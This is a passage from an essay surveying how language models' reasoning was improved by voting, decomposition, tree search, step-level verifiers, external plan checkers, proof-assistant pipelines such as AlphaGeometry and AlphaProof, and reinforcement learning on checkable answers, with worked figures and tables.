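| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |

Larger models gained more from voting, although a method that only compensated for a model's weakness should help larger models less. The gain shrank on tasks that were nearly solved. On an easier set of arithmetic problems, voting added 23.9 points for LaMDA, which started at 51.8%, but only 4.6 points for PaLM, which started at 94.7%.

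Voting works when a model's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The most common answer among 40 samples will then almost always be right. But if the right answer appears 30% of the time and one wrong answer appears 45% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it cannot choose between two essays or two proofs.

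Trained verifiers soon lost their early lead. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues list 55% as the earlier result for a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier, each with 175 billion parameters. A later GPT-3 model, not fine-tuned on GSM8K, reached 60.1% with a single chain of thought and 78.0% with voting.

### Decomposition and tree search

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to make each step easier. In their method, the model first splits a problem into a list of simpler ones, following examples in the prompt. The harness then has the model solve these in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next.

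"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested models on joining the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". With 12 words, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting was right 31.8% of the time and least-to-most prompting 74.0%. If mistakes on different words are independent, that is 90.9% and 97.5% accuracy per word. With four words, chain-of-thought prompting scored 84.2%, or 95.8% per word. Its individual steps therefore became less reliable as the list grew, which a calculation that assumes a fixed 95% accuracy per step leaves out. Least-to-most prompting lost only about one percentage point of accuracy per word from four words to 12.

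The most striking improvement was on SCAN, an artificial language in which "look thrice after jump" means JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Accuracy on long commands rose from 16.2% to 99.7%. But SCAN has a tiny grammar, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples in one prompt to cover the meaning of all its commands, so the prompts nearly stated the rules of the language.

On GSM8K, which has no such grammar, the same idea raised accuracy only from 60.87% to 62.39%. Accuracy rose from 39.07% to 45.23% on problems of five or more steps, but fell slightly on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the remaining problems once a person had split them by hand. This didn't surprise them, since knowing how to split a problem into manageable parts more or less solves it. They also acknowledged that examples of splitting word problems don't teach a model to split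 common-sense questions, so each domain needs a new prompt.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added search. Its best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. For example, a player given 4, 9, 10 and 13 can use 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 with one chain of thought solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first equation.

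In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 plays the Game of 24 by proposing several possible next equations. In separate calls, it judges three times whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The harness keeps the five most promising sets and repeats the process until it has three equations. This solved 74% of the games, compared with 45% when the harness kept only one set at each step.

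For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a search that extends one partial solution at a time and backtracks when a clue seems impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought prompting, and completely solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of the words right. GPT-4's ratings of the branches were a weak point, because it sometimes rejected a correct branch when it didn't recognise a rare word such as "agend".

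Searching with a language model used a lot of computation for small puzzles. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the search at about 70 states per Game of 24, with four model calls each, or about 280 calls per game. Each game has at most 3,888 possible sequences of three operations, and a conventional program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment was therefore interesting as a test of the search method rather than as a new way to play the game.

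### Verifiers that score each step

An outcome reward model can give a high score to a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead trained a process reward model. Labellers marked individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set much harder than GSM8K. To save effort, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model rated highly.

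The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product:

score = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct) × … × P(last step correct)

Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give 0.27, so one seriously doubtful step lowers the score more than mild doubt about all ten.

Lightman and colleagues used a process reward model's scores to pick the best of N solutions from a generator based on GPT-4, and solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The process reward model's lead over an outcome reward model and over voting widened as N grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with each method choosing from 100 samples, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8%, and voting 61.3%. Because the number of samples was the same, the difference came from how well each method chose among them.

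The two reward models had different training data, however, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which both types of model were trained on the same solutions. They labelled these solutions with the large process reward model because human labels would have cost too much. Feedback on steps still beat feedback on outcomes. The researchers also favoured feedback on steps for safety, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

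Later methods replaced much of the human labelling with computation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from a step and labels the step with the fraction that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. A newer method, PRIME, derives its step rewards from labels on final answers alone.

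Process reward models have not transferred well to new problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing ones typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. DeepSeek also tried process rewards and tree search without success while developing R1.

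### The limit of best-of-N

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. All N samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample independently has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 40% for 10 samples and 99.4% for 100. A perfect verifier would always pick a correct sample when there is one, so it would answer correctly at these rates.

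Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns an accepted answer at random. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 0.05, this share is 0.05 / 0.0975, or 51%. The system also needs at least one accepted answer, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0975)^N. Multiplying the two gives the chance of returning a right answer:

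| Samples | At least one is right | The system returns a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 51% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 51% |

The cap of 51% doesn't depend on N. Reducing f to 0.5% would raise the cap to 91%. But on a harder problem, with p = 0.01 and the original verifier, the cap is only 17%. The same verifier is therefore least useful on hard problems, where extra samples are most needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises this concern about unit tests and language models used as judges, since both accept some wrong solutions.

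When a verifier is used to pick the best answer, accuracy can eventually fall instead of levelling off as more samples are drawn, because it becomes more likely that some wrong answer will score higher than every right one. Cobbe and colleagues found that results with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap at a much larger scale. They took up to 10,000 samples per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the correct answers by voting and with a reward model. The largest improvement for any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

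This is the pattern in the table, except that coverage rises more gradually because a real test mixes easy and hard problems. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, coverage is 25% with one sample, about 55% with 100 and almost 100% with 10,000. The late gains all come from problems on which right answers are too rare for a vote to pick out.

Coverage on MATH probably includes some lucky guesses, because it requires only a correct final answer. Even a model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 samples. But guessing is unlikely to explain most of the gap for Llama. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its chains of thought that had reached correct answers on GSM8K, and over 90% contained valid reasoning, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to select.

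Repeated sampling did much better where an automatic check existed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

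However, the tests that picked out the successful attempts were the same ones that graded the benchmark, and a programmer fixing a new fault may have no test that detects it. Tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, and that tests for 35 of 122 programming-competition problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

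### Task knowledge and inference compute

The Game of 24 allows a fairly direct comparison between designing for a task and simply sampling more. Yao and colleagues found that at least one of 100 ordinary chains of thought was right in 49% of games, and the 100 chains took 6,700 generated tokens per game. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% with 5,500 tokens, but it cost more, at $0.74 per game compared with $0.47. A single chain of thought solved 4%, so repeated sampling with a perfect check accounts for 45 points of the 70-point improvement, and the tree's design accounts for the other 25.

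Some of those 25 points came from search in general and some from knowledge of the game. People had decided that each step should be one equation and had written the prompts for proposing and rating steps. A version without these game-specific choices sampled five strategies and voted for one, then sampled five solutions and voted again. It raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on common-sense questions, with 100 questions in each test. GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K, but a gain of four questions is still weak evidence for a general method.

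The tree search also depended heavily on the model it used. With GPT-3.5, it solved 19% of the games. When GPT-3.5 proposed the equations and GPT-4 rated them, it solved 31%. When GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 rated, it solved 64%, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings.

A practical way to separate general methods from task knowledge is to ask what people must redo for a new kind of problem:

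| Method | Work needed for a new kind of problem | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | Collect problems with known answers | Learning and inference compute |
| Self-consistency | Write a few worked examples | Inference compute |
| Least-to-most prompting | Write new examples of how to split problems | Task knowledge, especially on SCAN |
| Tree of Thoughts | Redefine a step and how to rate it | Inference compute, then search and task knowledge |
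| Process reward model | Label steps, by hand or by sampling | Human judgement at first, later computation |

By this measure, the bitter lesson counts against hand-written decompositions much more than against voting or learned verifiers, which do not prescribe how to solve a problem and can use more computation. Voting and verifiers are limited instead by how well they identify correct answers.

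### Planning and the case for external verifiers

The strongest argument that language models would always need outside structure came from research on planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves.

Kambhampati and colleagues mainly tested models on Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. If A is on B and the goal is B on A, the hand must lift A, put it on the table, pick up B and place it on A. The best model solved 59.3% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems but misleading names for the actions and objects, no model exceeded 4.3%. New names make no difference to a conventional planner, so the researchers concluded that the models were approximately retrieving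 plans they had seen before.

They also made a theoretical argument that a language model cannot be reasoning in a principled way, because it spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the question is. This argument applies best to a model that answers immediately, since a model that writes a longer chain of thought for a harder problem spends more computation on it.

When GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, criticising its own attempts made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring it had already found. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them.

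Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model proposes a plan, external critics check it, and the harness returns the errors they find to the model for another attempt. If the critics never accept an invalid plan, neither does the whole system, although it may fail to find a plan. The critics need rules, which a language model can draft but people must correct. The researchers openly compared this process to older knowledge-based AI and criticised the field's turn away from human expertise, so they disagreed with Sutton as well as with enthusiasts for language models.

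A few months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that it solved 97.8% of the same Blocksworld problems without an external critic. LLM-Modulo with an older model had solved 82% of a subset of them. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

It still solved only 23.63% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible, it recognised this only 27% of the time and usually wrote an invalid plan. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, while a conventional planner solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, recommended using reasoning models inside LLM-Modulo as better but still fallible generators.

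Newer models overcame most of the weakness on long plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks in eight domains. The paper's current version includes a model from 2026. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks. The models had no tools and no loop of critics, and a separate program checked each plan. A second version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings.

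| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. At 95% accuracy per step and with no corrections, a 200-step plan would succeed about once in 28,000 attempts. The newer models must either make far fewer mistakes or correct them before giving the final plan.

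The result with random names also weakens the claim that models only retrieve plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle such as Sokoban from its structure, which could have helped it. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with normal ones. Some models are still sensitive to names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports that renaming everything reduced one model's success on Blocksworld from 67.5% to 40.0%.

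The claim that language models cannot plan is no longer true. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training for reasoning, and none of it came from a planning pipeline. The winning planner was also a general method. Conventional planners accept any problem in a standard formal language and search for a solution, rather than following a recipe hand-written for these domains, so in Sutton's terms this was closer to a contest between two general methods. The planners still need far less computation, typically seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

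The argument for checking plans externally has held up better than the argument that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a separate checker a user could not be sure which of its plans were valid. A sound checker gives the same guarantee for a plan from GPT-3.5 as for one from Gemini. Because it doesn't prescribe how to find the plan, a stronger model gives no reason to remove it.

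## Proof pipelines built on symbolic engines and proof assistants, 2020 to 2025

Proof assistants such as Lean reject invalid proofs, just as a sound plan checker rejects invalid plans, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and still return only correct proofs. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers built increasingly capable systems around proof assistants and around symbolic engines, which derive conclusions by applying fixed rules. All of these systems checked proofs exactly, but they differed in how much of the proof search people had designed in advance.

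### How a program searches for a formal proof

People usually write a Lean proof as a series of tactics. A tactic is a command that changes the proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain. This proof shows that 2ab is never greater than a² + b²:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  nlinarith
```

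The proof state starts with two real numbers and one goal. The "have" line adds the fact that (a − b)² is at least zero, which Lean accepts because its library contains a theorem, sq_nonneg, about all squares. Since (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², the goal follows by rearranging this fact. The tactic nlinarith finds the rearrangement automatically, which leaves no goals and completes the proof. If the "have" line had claimed that (a − b)² is greater than zero, Lean would have reported an error, because the library theorem doesn't prove that claim, which is false when a = b.

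To automate the search, a program gives the proof state to a language model, which proposes several tactics. Lean runs each one and returns an error or a new state. The program picks a state to extend and repeats the process until no goals are left. If ten tactics work at every state, there are ten billion sequences of ten tactics, so the search is impractical unless the model ranks promising tactics first. Some tactics, such as induction, split a goal into several, and the program has to prove them all.

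The "have" line is the hard one to find, because (a − b)² appears nowhere in the goal and a program could write any statement in its place. The rest of the proof is routine once that line is found.

Early provers of this kind used models with fewer than a billion parameters because one search calls the model many times. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) lists two of the best Lean results at the time on miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems. A version of GPT-f, a prover OpenAI introduced in 2020, solved 36.6% of the test problems, and HyperTree Proof Search solved 41.0%.

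### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Jiang and colleagues wanted to make use of mathematics written in ordinary language, which is plentiful. The largest collection of formal proofs, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, took up less than 0.6 gigabytes. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. A person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language.
2. A language model turns the draft into a formal outline, which states the intermediate claims in Isabelle but leaves their proofs blank.
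3. Automatic provers try to fill each blank. They start with 11 standard tactics and then use Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that runs several conventional theorem provers.

One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square:

28(a − 5/28)² = 28a² − 10a + 25/28

The left-hand side is never negative and 25/28 is less than 1, so 28a² − 10a + 1 is never negative either. The outline breaks this argument into a chain of small claims that an automatic prover can handle.

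On the miniF2F test problems, the automatic provers alone solved 20.9%. The pipeline solved 39.3% with drafts written by people and 38.9% with drafts by Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It had up to 100 attempts at an outline for each problem, so part of its gain over the provers alone may come from extra computation. Comparisons between versions of the pipeline are fairer because each version had the same number of attempts. The score fell to 34.0% without drafts, and to 30.3% when the language model had to write complete formal proofs with no provers to fill the gaps.

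A draft didn't have to be correct to lead to a valid formal proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had done so, and 21 were wrong or meaningless. In 13 of these cases the system had made little use of the draft, and in the other eight the model writing the outline had corrected it or skipped the bad steps. Because the pipeline ends with an exact check, errors in earlier stages can only waste time.

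Better drafts stopped helping fairly early, however. The pipeline solved 199 of the 488 miniF2F problems with drafts from the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, and the same number with drafts from the 540-billion-parameter version. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the outlines and the automatic provers had become the bottleneck. A pipeline's structure can limit the gains from better models in this way, because a stronger model in one stage helps little when the later stages are fixed.

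### AlphaGeometry

Geometry has few formal proofs for a model to learn from, partly because its problems are awkward to express in Lean. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described AlphaGeometry, a system that generates its own proofs to learn from. It combines a hand-built deduction engine with a language model and works in a small language designed for classical geometry.

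The engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, then so does this one". The other does algebra with angles, ratios and distances, which it writes as linear equations. The ratio AB : CD = EF : GH, for example, becomes

log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

The engine solves all such equations together by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. For example, it can deduce b = d from a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new, usually within seconds or a few minutes.

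Many olympiad proofs require adding a point to the figure, which the engine cannot do. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a triangle ABC with AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine runs out of deductions, and the language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal and the engine finishes the proof. An auxiliary point like D plays the same role as (a − b)² in the Lean example.

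Trinh and colleagues trained the model to propose such points without any proofs by people:

1. A program generates nearly a billion random figures.
2. The engine deduces everything it can about each figure.
3. For each conclusion, the program traces back which starting facts and deductions the proof needs.
4. If the proof needs a point that the statement of the theorem does not, the program moves that point out of the statement and into the proof, as a construction for the model to learn.

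After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which contained auxiliary constructions. They trained a model with only 151 million parameters on all the proofs, then trained it further on the 9 million. For each problem, the model proposes constructions, and the engine tries to finish the proof after each one. The search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions at a time and continues for up to 16 rounds.

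Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students:

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from human-designed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

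The version with human-designed rules ran on 250 parallel processors for an hour and a half, to match the computation that AlphaGeometry used. With the same engine and similar computation, learning where to add points therefore worked better than using hand-written rules. This seems to support the bitter lesson in a small way, although the system still had a lot of built-in structure.

Later work suggests that the symbolic engine and plain trial and error deserve more of the credit for AlphaGeometry's results than the original comparison gave them. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that a fully symbolic system using Wu's method came within four problems of AlphaGeometry, and that combining AlphaGeometry with Wu's method solved 27 of the 30 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic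 Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, and that a new set of hand-designed rules solved 28. These scores come from different programs, so they don't show that random points work as well as learned ones in the same system.

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved almost every part of AlphaGeometry. They rewrote the symbolic engine, which cut its average time on a set of 25 problems from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. They also generated about 300 million theorems, trained larger models based on Google's Gemini, and ran several kinds of search in parallel that shared the facts they had proved. They translated all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of these, compared with 27 for AlphaGeometry, and the new engine solved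 16 by itself.

Chervonyi and colleagues had also extended the problem language, which raised its coverage of IMO geometry problems from 66% to 88%. Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve could not be expressed in the language because they involved inequalities or a variable number of points. More search could not have solved those six unless people first extended the language, so most of the remaining failures came from the hand-built part of the system.

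The special geometry language also turned out to be unnecessary, since a model trained on the same data in English did as well. When Chervonyi and colleagues asked their models for complete proofs without the engine, the models could not finish any, although most of the individual steps were valid. The researchers took this as a sign that language models might eventually manage without the engine, but expected such tools to stay essential until models became faster and stopped making things up.

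### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works in Lean, so nobody had to build a separate engine for each branch of mathematics. It combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the learning method previously used to master chess and Go (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

Reinforcement learning needs many problems, and few existed in Lean. The developers therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Translation errors do limited damage at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and Lean can check any proof or disproof the system finds.

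Over several weeks, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of statements by searching over possible tactics. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data, which made the model more likely to find similar steps. As the model improved, it could solve harder problems, and those proofs provided more training data. Nobody had to supply worked solutions to these problems.

*AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof contributor Julian Schrittwieser, adds detail about the search. Each point in the search tree is an unfinished Lean proof. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search scores the split by its hardest part. If one part looks 90% likely to be provable and another 20%, the whole split is at most 20% likely to be provable, so the search should not favor it because of the easy part.

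AlphaProof also continued to learn during the contest. For each problem it had not yet solved, it generated variations, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. A variation might restrict a claim about all whole numbers to even ones. This method used inference compute to improve the model for one problem, whereas best-of-N only draws more samples from an unchanged model.

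At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. It added a point E on the line from B to the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, chosen to make AEB a right angle, which creates several pairs of similar triangles. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions each earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

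The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand. In a contest, unlike in training, a mistranslation can mean solving the wrong problem.

Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The paper notes limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to a Nature Asia summary (2025). By the time it was published, general models working in ordinary language had already reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. The AlphaProof line has since moved into software. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal.

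### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and learned decomposition

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* made the division into outline and gaps a permanent part of the pipeline. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division mainly to produce training data.

Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof. In the earlier example, a model could write the claim that (a − b)² is at least zero and put "sorry" where the proof would go. Ren and colleagues prompted a general model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan a proof in ordinary language and write it as a Lean outline of unproved claims. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove the claims one by one, and could use earlier claims as facts in later proofs.

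The researchers looked for problems that the small prover could not solve whole but could solve in pieces. For each one, they joined the pieces into a complete Lean proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's written plan. This produced only a few hundred examples, which they used along with a larger set of Lean proofs to fine-tune a 671-billion-parameter model. The model learned to write the plan and the whole proof in one go.

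In each round of the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for every proof that Lean accepted and 0 for the rest. Its proofs often departed from its plans, so early in training Ren and colleagues added a penalty for leaving out planned steps. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. The penalty is a hand-designed addition to Lean's verdict, which doesn't depend on whether a proof follows a plan.

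The finished model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of 658 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. When prompted to skip the written reasoning, it solved 76.7% of the miniF2F problems with 1,024 attempts. Answers with reasoning averaged about 6,750 tokens and answers without it about 760, so 32 attempts with reasoning solved more problems than 1,024 without it while using less than a third as many tokens. The reasoning mode had also received the extra reinforcement learning, so the written reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

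The results also raise doubts about searching one tactic at a time. BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter system that searches this way, reached 70.8% on miniF2F with a budget of about 2.5 million samples per problem. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 75.6% with 32 complete proof attempts per problem. This is not a clean comparison of the two methods, because the DeepSeek model had learned partly from the outputs of its larger version. Still, a good score no longer required tree search, which people had considered central to automated proof.

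### What people built into each system

The four systems look alike from a distance, with a language model on one side and exact logic on the other. The differences are easier to see when their parts are sorted into subject knowledge, procedure and tests of success:

| System | Subject knowledge | Procedure | Test of success | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | Isabelle's library and tactics | Three fixed stages, with 20 hand-written examples of outlines | Isabelle | Writing drafts and outlines |
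| AlphaGeometry | Geometric rules, algebra and a special language | Add a point, run the engine, repeat | The engine derives the goal | Which points to add |
| AlphaProof | Lean's library | Tree search and training on variations | Lean | Which tactics to try |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean's library | Outlines used to make training data, and an early penalty for ignoring the plan | Lean | Planning and writing whole proofs |

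AlphaGeometry depends most on built-in knowledge. Trinh and colleagues say that to apply the same approach to another field, people would need to supply that field's definitions, a generator of random problems, a symbolic engine, and a way to trace the engine's conclusions back to their premises. They expect that building the engine would require deep expertise.

AlphaProof is not evidence for hand-built reasoning pipelines, because it relies mostly on search and learning, the two methods that Sutton recommended. People designed its tree search, but they did not build in any instructions for proving an inequality or a theorem about primes. AlphaProof does draw on a great deal of human mathematics from Lean's library, its training problems, and the text used to train its language model. It therefore started with more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules of Go.

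### Exact solvers as components

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued more generally in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (2025) that language models are more powerful, dependable and efficient as components of a carefully designed system than on their own. His simplest example is a model that cannot count the letter r in a word but can write a line of Python that does. A better model could count the letters itself, but he estimated that this would cost about a million times as much per word. He also described an Amazon product in which a language model extracts rules from a set of documents and facts from an AI system's answer. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, then checks that the facts are consistent with the rules.

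Brooker saw no conflict between using solvers and Sutton's bitter lesson. He argued that the lesson warns against building in how people think they think, while a solver contains what computer science has discovered about computation. He conceded in a footnote that the rules some solvers use to guide their search may partly encode human thinking, and that more computation might find better rules.

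His argument about efficiency is stronger than his argument about ability. He wrote that language models alone could never do some of the things these systems can do, and similar claims have held up poorly, as the planning results of 2025 and 2026 show. But it makes little sense to use a huge neural network, however capable it becomes, for arithmetic that a processor can do with very little computation.

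The usual reply is that a general model can learn when to call a solver, so people don't have to design the system around the solver. AlphaGeometry's designers wrote its loop so that the engine runs after every new point. GPT-4, put into the same loop without special training, solved only one more problem than the engine alone. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much training can help. Its agent, InternGeometry, solved 44 of 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2, after training on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2 used. That count excludes any mathematics the underlying language model learned in pre-training.

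InternGeometry still relied on a symbolic engine, and most of the problems it missed required calculations the engine could not perform. So the reply to Brooker is a stronger argument against the fixed loop around the solver than against the solver itself. Later work in Lean suggests the same. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an elaborate agent that solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent, which only alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

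## Reinforcement learning moves the reasoning procedure into the model, 2024 to 2026

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from whether Lean accepted their proofs. The same kind of training works for reasoning in ordinary language whenever a program can check the final answer. From 2024, it produced models that split problems into parts, checked their own results and changed approach when they got stuck. Engineers had previously used prompts and code to make models follow these steps.

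### One update from four answers

Suppose a training problem asks for the sum of the first ten squares, which is 385. The model writes four answers. In two of them it uses the formula n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 and gets 385. In the other two it adds the squares one by one, getting 385 in one and, through a slip, 375 in the other. A program compares each result with 385 and gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so DeepSeek's formula gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one an advantage of −1.73.

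To see how this changes a method of reasoning, imagine that the model makes only one choice, between using the formula and adding, and that each has a probability of 50%. The probabilities depend on a score for each option. The update to the formula's score is an average over the four answers:

change in score = average of advantage × (1 if the answer used the formula, otherwise 0, minus 0.5)

= (0.58 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.5 − 0.58 × 0.5 + 1.73 × 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.29

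The score for adding falls by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the probability of using the formula rises from 50% to 64%. Real training takes much smaller steps over many answers, because one mistake in two attempts is weak evidence that adding is a bad method. The check covered only the final number, so nobody had to tell the model which method was more reliable.

The strength of the signal depends on how many of the four answers are right:

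| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

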